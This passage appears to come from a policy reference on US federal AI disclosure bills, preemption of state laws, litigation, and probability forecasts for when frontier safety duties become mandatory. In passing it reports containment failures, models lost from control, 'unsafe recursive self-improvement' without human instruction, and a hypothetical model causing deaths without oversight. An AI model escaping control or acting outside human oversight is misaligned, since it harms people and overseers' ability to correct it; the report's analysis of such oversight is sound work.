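The short periods also depend on starting with the collective pledges. California's period is two years for safety frameworks if it starts with Anthropic's first one, in September 2023, and seven years for model reports if it starts with the 2018 paper on model cards. Seven years is still shorter than the period in all but two of the 20 earlier cases.

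## How close is the United States to a national AI disclosure law?

Members of both parties have written detailed proposals for a national AI disclosure law, but neither chamber of Congress has passed one. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act, would require much of what California already requires, plus independent audits. It would also stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects, which is the main point of dispute. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends that day. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump, who favours self-regulation, can veto what they pass.

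### What the proposals would make compulsory

| Proposal | Stage | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, independent audits |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks |
| Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Announced in July 2026; Republican objection on 29 September | Government testing before release |
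| Senator Cantwell's framework | Principles published on 7 October 2026, without bill text | Continuous testing, independent audits, public disclosure of risks, incident reports |
| Bipartisan Senate talks | No agreed text | Reasonable precautions, with proof on request |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would use the same computing threshold as the state laws and divide developers into three tiers, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

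- **All frontier developers** would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.
- **Large developers** would also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed it. They would have to publish a redacted audit report.
- **Very large developers** would also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

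The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on AI spending as well as revenue, so a company that earns $200 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI development would count as large. The same company is too small for the strictest duties in California, New York and Illinois, which start at $500 million in revenue.

The top tier addresses a weakness in Illinois's audits, which mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive analysis, draws the same distinction between checking compliance and judging whether safety practices are adequate. But the bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and applying it can require estimating the chance of catastrophe more precisely than anyone currently can. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe.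 If the verifier puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails.

The bill would require reports of more kinds of incidents than state law does. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model or having its weights stolen, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which California's law doesn't seem to cover. The reporting deadline would be 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

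The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill would not require developers to give the government access to every frontier model before release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make frameworks and first audits due a year after enactment. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. Agencies often miss such deadlines, as CISA has with its cyber incident rule. A delay in licensing verifiers would matter most, because very large developers could not hire a licensed verifier until Commerce had licensed some. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, so the July text is unlikely to be final.

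The SAFE AI Act has similar aims but would leave states free to go further. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, propose civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They were still seeking advice on the bill's wording in November.

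A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is almost the reverse of the FRONTIER Act. It would require the government to test the most advanced models before release but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Warner promised to keep pushing after a Republican objection blocked his AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator can stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass by unanimous consent, so the objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

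A framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would combine the two approaches. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards, and government and outside testers would check models against them. Developers would have to report incidents such as "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. A committee aide said the penalties have not been decided, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

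The Senate talks have centred on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Such a duty would not by itself require companies to disclose anything. But the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies would then have to give information to the government, though the public might never see it.

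An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy (ARI, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Should federal law replace state law?

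A federal law can set a minimum, called a floor, or it can replace state rules and so act as a ceiling too. Suppose Congress requires an audit every year and Illinois later wants one every six months. Illinois can require the extra audit only if the federal law is not also a ceiling.

In June 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors said they would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

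The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has a narrower bar on state laws. It would block state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but not laws that protect children or regulate the use of AI. However, the official summary mentions no three-year limit. It also says the bar applies to "new" obligations, yet names the three existing state laws as targets. Unless Congress clarifies this, a court may have to decide whether those laws stay in force.

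Supporters of replacing state laws with a national one argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should answer to one set of rules. In a March 2026 framework, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte argues that a national law would give developers clear rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. States already set different deadlines for reporting incidents.

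Opponents of preemption reply that states have acted while Congress stalled. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum requirements into a federal maximum. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states as "laboratories of democracy" testing different approaches to AI law.

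The patchwork of state laws is not yet very burdensome, because the three frontier laws are similar and their strictest duties apply to a handful of rich companies. Supporters of replacing these laws with a national one have a stronger argument about the future, since dozens of states could pass their own versions, as they did with breach notification.

The case against a ceiling is strongest where federal officials could not keep the law up to date. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this concern by letting Commerce revise the minimum requirements for frameworks. But Commerce could only raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold, Commerce could not extend the law to that company, and the Act might stop states from regulating it themselves.

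Some critics would accept a compromise. LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". ARI's terms for a federal law also include narrow, conditional preemption. A deal should be easier to reach than it was on breach notification, because only three states have frontier laws so far and the proposed federal duties are in some ways stricter than theirs.

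### Votes, vetoes and the calendar

In early September, after the summer's incidents, senators from both parties expected to introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a split over how far the bill should go. The draft under discussion would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

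The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The talks were still unfinished in early December, with about four weeks left before the new Congress.

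On 16 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, also urged House leaders to act after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). In June, the House Science Committee had approved a measure to give the federal AI standards centre a permanent legal basis, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. No related bill had clearly progressed further by 16 September, and this one would not make anyone disclose more, because the centre mainly works with companies that volunteer their models.

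In January, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and committees start again. Democratic control should help, because the majority decides which bills get hearings and votes, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will still need Republican support. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

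Trump's position leaves some room for a bargain. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), but it wants Congress to replace state AI laws. Many Democrats want federal requirements and could offer preemption of state laws in exchange. The FRONTIER Act is roughly this trade. But Democrats who expect a more favourable president in 2029 may prefer to wait, especially if more states pass laws in the meantime.

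September's Reuters/Ipsos poll found wide public concern about AI safety, but it did not measure whether people would choose a federal law or state laws, or how many would change their vote over the issue. The White House accord may reduce the pressure on Congress because members can argue that companies are already acting.

The companies want different things. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. By June 2026 it had published its own blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) examines that blueprint clause by clause. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. Trahan's office says "industry stakeholders" endorse the FRONTIER Act. This resembles the split among food companies over nutrition labels. But companies may support a federal law mainly because it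 would override state laws, and may withdraw that support if Congress instead set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

### What could remove the existing duties

Republicans have twice tried and failed to block state AI laws without setting federal duties in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Republican leaders dropped a similar measure from the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. A Democratic Congress would be even less likely to pass a moratorium that sets no federal duties.

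Even a bill with federal duties could leave a gap between state and federal requirements. The FRONTIER Act would give companies up to a year to publish their frameworks. If the bar on state laws applied from the day of enactment, companies could spend most of that year with no legal duty to have one. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

After the second attempt failed, Trump turned to executive power. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order with four main parts:

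1. The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department would identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
3. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
4. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, would consider a national AI reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.

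The fourth part could in theory create a national disclosure requirement without a vote in Congress. But Congress has never clearly given the FCC power over AI developers, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a standard.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Frontier laws would be a different target, and one argument against them is that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. But the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Like the pork law, SB 53 treats businesses in and outside California the same.

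Companies can also argue that disclosure laws compel them to speak. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. No court appears to have blocked any of the three frontier laws.

The Ninth Circuit's November ruling on California's climate laws suggests that the parts of SB 53 most open to legal challenge are its catastrophic-risk assessments. A report that someone stole a model's weights discloses a fact about a company's own operations, like the emissions figures that the court let California require. But a developer could argue that assessing whether its model might cause a catastrophe is as speculative as the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. It could also cite the White House accord as a less burdensome alternative.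 California could reply that the assessments concern the developer's own product, and that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own methods.

A federal law would face the same objection, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has listed the June draft's implications for free expression as a subject for further study. If a court struck down the federal reporting duties but upheld the ban on state ones, developers could have fewer legal duties than they do now.

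## When might the remaining voluntary AI commitments become legally required?

A federal law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or model reports has about a 15 percent chance of passing by the end of 2027, and about an even chance by the end of 2030. Federal requirements to report incidents, undergo audits or give the government early access are about as likely, or slightly less so. Even a law passed in 2027 might not bind companies until 2028 or 2029. If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, state and European laws will probably be the only ones in force when the most powerful systems arrive.

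### What would settle each forecast

Each forecast is about an event that a reader could check on a given date. A new federal duty counts only if it is mandatory, is backed by a legal remedy, and applies to frontier developers generally rather than to one company.

1. Publication duty: Congress enacts a statute that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or reports on new models.
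2. Incident duty: a federal statute or final agency rule requires frontier developers to report AI safety incidents to the government. CISA's planned rule on cyber incidents counts only if it specifically covers harm that a developer's own models cause to others.
3. Audit duty: a federal statute or final rule requires an outside party to evaluate developers' models or audit their safety practices.
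4. Government access: a federal statute, final rule or executive order requires developers to let the government examine new frontier models before release.
5. First penalty: a court or regulator orders a developer to pay for breaking a disclosure duty in a frontier AI law, or the developer pays to settle such a case. The EU's law, the three state laws and any later federal law all qualify.
6. Loss of state duties: a federal statute or court order stops California, New York or Illinois from enforcing its duty on frameworks, model reports or incidents for at least 30 days, while no federal duty of the same kind is in force.

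### The arithmetic for a publication duty

The earlier cases suggest that a voluntary scheme has a 2 to 7 percent chance of becoming mandatory each year, with 4 percent as the central estimate. At 4 percent a year, counting from early December 2026, the chance of a law is about 4 percent by the end of 2027 and 15 percent by the end of 2030. Three adjustments raise these figures.

The first adjustment is for AI's faster record. California made safety frameworks mandatory after 1.4 years and model reports after 2.2, but it was the fastest of 50 states. Since the White House pledges of July 2023, states without such a law have had about 167 state-years in which to pass one. Three did, a rate of 1.8 percent a year for each state. Congress has passed no such law in the same 3.4 years, and state laws may reduce the need for a federal one. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to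 mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules. A factor of 1.5 therefore seems enough, and it raises the yearly rate from 4 to 6 percent.

The second adjustment accounts for causes that seem to bring mandates sooner. An earlier law elsewhere has the best evidence, but the first adjustment already covers it. The remaining causes are the incidents of summer 2026, the companies' interest in a single national rule, and bills that are ready to pass. It also helps that the duty is modest, since CSIS found that state AI bills mirroring industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Together, these points justify multiplying the rate by perhaps 2.5, to 15 percent. This is the weakest step in the calculation because nobody has measured how much such causes speed up a mandate.

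The third adjustment is for Congress, which has been active but has passed little. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus that week, and Trump still opposed regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December: a full draft of the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. None of them would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. Dropping that override should please many Democrats, but it removes the main thing the White House wanted from a federal law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte,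 who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, which roughly offsets the risk of a filibuster or veto. The rate therefore stays at 15 percent in 2027. It falls to 12 percent in 2028, when the election will take up much of Congress's time, and rises to 22.5 percent in 2029 and 2030, after Trump's term ends.

| Period | Years | Yearly rate | Rate × years | Running total | Chance of a law by the end |
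|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 to end of 2027 | 1.07 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 2028 | 1 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 2029 and 2030 | 2 | 22.5% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 52% |

The last column is 1 − exp(−running total), the same formula as in the historical calculation.

The result depends heavily on the starting rate. The next table keeps all three adjustments and changes only that.

| Historical rate used | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
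|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 13% | 31% |
| 4% | 15% | 24% | 52% |
| 7% | 24% | 39% | 72% |

The factor for causes matters just as much. Removing it lowers the chances to 6, 11 and 25 percent, while raising it from 2.5 to 4 increases them to 23, 36 and 69 percent.

### The other five forecasts

An incident duty is slightly more likely than a publication duty, because an agency might be able to impose one without Congress. The White House task force has already told companies to report rogue behaviour, so officials would only have to turn that request into a rule. A House bill from June would also create a related duty for developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The calculation is the same as for publication, except that the factor for causes is 3, which gives a rate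 of 18 percent in 2027.

An audit duty is less likely. Only Illinois has passed one, so the estimate includes no adjustment for AI's record. Some companies are open to audits, though. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, and six companies accepted outside audits in the White House accord. Deciding what an auditor would measure is harder. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's cyber and biological capabilities. Applying a factor of 2.5 for causes gives a rate of 10 percent in 2027, which then changes in proportion to the rate for publication.

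Government access is the hardest to judge because the Trump administration already has a good deal of informal control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models. An official blamed how the company had responded to security concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. In July the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

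*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this system "de facto" licensing and notes that the administration has not published the framework behind it. The system is not a general legal duty. The executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing and provides for 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

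Congress or the president could still create a formal duty. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026). It would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The estimate for access uses no adjustment for AI's record and a factor of 3 for causes, which gives 12 percent a year. The rate is constant because a president could act at any time.

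Compulsory access would be less useful if the testers lacked independence. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The time earlier regulators took to punish anyone is a better guide to when the first penalty will come. Ireland fined Twitter 2.6 years after the European breach rules began to apply, and Cruise agreed to pay a penalty 3.2 years after the American order on vehicle crashes. From January 2027, four authorities will be able to enforce AI disclosure laws, which should produce a penalty sooner than if there were only one. But they supervise only a few developers and may prefer to settle problems quietly. A 25 percent chance of a first penalty in 2027, and a 40 percent chance in each later year if there hasn't been one yet, seems reasonable.

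Courts are more likely than Congress to overturn state duties, since the three bills of December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place. Lawsuits have already led to the suspension of two of the three American climate disclosure mandates adopted in 2023 and 2024. According to State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation*, Trump's order of December 2025 exempts laws on child safety, data centre permits and government procurement, so frontier safety laws are also open to challenge under it. The estimated chance of state duties being overturned is 7 percent a year.

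The table gives this reference's own estimates of the chance that each event happens by the date shown. For the federal duties, the event is enactment.

| Event | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal publication duty | 15% | 24% | 52% |
| Federal incident duty | 18% | 29% | 58% |
| Federal audit duty | 10% | 17% | 39% |
| Compulsory government access before release | 12% | 22% | 39% |
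| First penalty under a frontier AI disclosure law | 23% | 49% | 77% |
| Loss of a state duty without a federal equivalent | 7% | 13% | 25% |

The figures come directly from the calculation, so a difference of a few points between two rows means little. One bill could create several of the four federal duties at once, so the chance of at least one by the end of 2030 is perhaps 65 percent, far less than the sum of their individual probabilities.

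### When companies would have to comply

Unless a court or Congress intervenes, New York's duties and the first of Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties follow a year later. Duties under a new federal law would take longer. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gave companies a year to comply. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. An executive order on government access could apply within months.

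These estimates assume a fixed delay between enactment and application for each duty.

| Federal duty | Assumed delay | In force by end of 2027 | In force by end of 2028 | In force by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1 year | 1% | 15% | 40% |
| Incident reports | 1 year | 1% | 18% | 45% |
| Audits | 18 months | Under 1% | 6% | 23% |
| Government access | 6 months | 7% | 17% | 35% |

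The delays could easily be longer. When an agency had to write the details of earlier mandates, the delay was typically about three years. A delay that long would lower the chance of a publication duty being in force by the end of 2030 from 40 percent to 15 percent.

### What other forecasters expect

Few outside forecasts cover exactly these events, and most concern only 2026. On Metaculus, a site that combines its members' predictions, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent in July 2026, with 820 forecasters. That is higher than the 15 percent given here for a publication duty, despite the shorter period, because the question's conditions are easier to meet. A single new safety requirement on any private AI developer is enough, and it can come from an executive order. Manifold's copy of the question, which has the same title and quotes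 this definition, stood at 26 percent in May.

Prices on Polymarket, a betting market, implied a 28 percent chance in mid-May that a federal AI safety bill would become law by the end of 2026, according to a copy of the market page, *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027*. By 30 May the implied chance had fallen to 13 percent, according to *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026). Traders had bet only about $99,000 in the market's first six months, so a few of them could have moved the price.

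The strictest question had the lowest forecast probability. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required a substantive statute to pass both chambers and become law before 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* lists a consensus probability of 1 percent in December 2025, but only 19 days remained by then.

Two older Metaculus forecasts look further ahead:

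- Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows a 35 percent chance that a law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 13 percent a year, close to the rates used here for audits and government access.
- Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) put the chance of a formal federal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028 at 10 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Only 18 people had taken part. A veto is also a bigger step than access, and the forecast dates from June 2025, a year before the export controls on Anthropic.

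Some Manifold pages give much higher probabilities, but they deserve little weight. *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a very small play-money market, gives a 64 percent chance of a national law with safety requirements before 2028, 69 percent before 2029 and 66 percent before 2030. The last two figures are inconsistent, since any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists a 49 percent chance that the United States will require a licence to develop frontier models by 2028.

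### Few cases, one election

AI's own record is too short to replace the older cases in this forecast, even if salad dressing and railway accounts seem irrelevant to AI. Congress has gone 3.4 years without turning the 2023 pledges into law. One standard way to estimate the rate of something that hasn't happened yet is to count half an event, which gives 0.5 ÷ 3.4, or about 15 percent a year. This matches the adjusted rate for a publication duty, but mostly by luck, because the 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to 74 percent. The older cases are useful mainly because they make both ends of that interval look unlikely.

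Twenty cases are also too few to support a precise figure. If the starting figure is 2 percent instead of 7, the chance of a publication duty by the end of 2030 falls by more than half, and the adjustments add uncertainty. The estimates are more reliable as a ranking. For example, a first penalty is likely to come before a federal audit duty, and 2027 is too early to expect most federal duties to be in force.

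The objection about elections is stronger, because the yearly rate may depend on who becomes president in January 2029 rather than stay steady. If the next president supports a disclosure law and the rate rises to 40 percent in 2029 and 2030, the chance of a publication duty by the end of 2030 is 66 percent. If the next president opposes one and the rate falls to 8 percent, the chance is 36 percent. The estimate of 52 percent is close to the average of the two, so it is more useful before the election than after the winner is known.

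AI is likely to be a larger issue in that election than in earlier ones. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. They also expect campaign spending on AI to far exceed that of the midterms, and some of it will probably go toward opposing new duties.

### If a serious incident happens

LawAI notes that AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures in the summer of 2026. No federal law has followed. The estimates already account for those failures.

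A deadlier or costlier incident could have a larger effect. Suppose that in early January 2027 a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic event under state law. Detailed bills are ready, but past disasters have often led to voluntary schemes or no law at all. It therefore seems reasonable to triple the yearly rates for publication, incident and audit duties for one year, then return them to normal. The rate for government access quadruples because the president could act without Congress.

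The ordinary estimates are in brackets.

| Federal duty enacted | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 37% (15%) | 44% (24%) | 64% (52%) |
| Incident reports | 42% (18%) | 50% (29%) | 71% (58%) |
| Audits | 26% (10%) | 32% (17%) | 50% (39%) |
| Government access | 39% (12%) | 46% (22%) | 57% (39%) |

Even then, each duty would more likely than not remain unenacted at the end of 2027. Congress might respond with a different kind of law, such as one granting the power to shut models down, and leave publication voluntary. The incident would also make a first penalty more likely, and might make judges less willing to suspend a state's safety law soon afterward.

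The ordinary estimates already allow for such an incident, so they should fall a little if none occurs. If the chance of one in early 2027 were 10 percent, for example, the chance of a publication duty by the end of that year would be 37 percent with the incident and between 12 and 13 percent without it.

### Would the duties arrive before much more powerful AI?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved much earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one researcher's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. The group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved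 them much earlier. All the forecasters in that update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

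The table compares the two views, using late 2027 for the AI Futures Project and 2040 for Erdil.

| Disclosure | In force by late 2027? | In force by 2040? |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, model reports and incident reports in California, New York and the EU | Yes, unless blocked | Yes, unless repealed or blocked |
| Capability tests in the EU | Yes | Yes, unless repealed |
| Independent audits in Illinois | No, they begin in January 2028 | Yes, unless repealed or blocked |
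| Compulsory federal access before release | Probably not | More likely than not |
| Federal publication and incident duties | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| Federal audit duty | Almost certainly not | More likely than not |

On Erdil's timeline, even a slow Congress has time to act. A publication duty has a 41 percent chance of passing before 2040 at the unadjusted historical rate of 4 percent a year, and an 86 percent chance at 15 percent a year.

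On the faster timeline, the existing state and European duties matter most, but those that begin at release may come too late, because a company would probably use an AI researcher on its own projects before selling it. The most useful duties would then be those that cover internal use, such as the confidential risk summaries California requires. The accord's audits could also begin in 2027, but they would be voluntary.

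Rapid progress may bring laws sooner. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a federal bill, according to LawAI. But legislators may notice such advances late, since even experts have underestimated them. In autumn 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. A law passed in response to such an advance would still need months or years to take effect.
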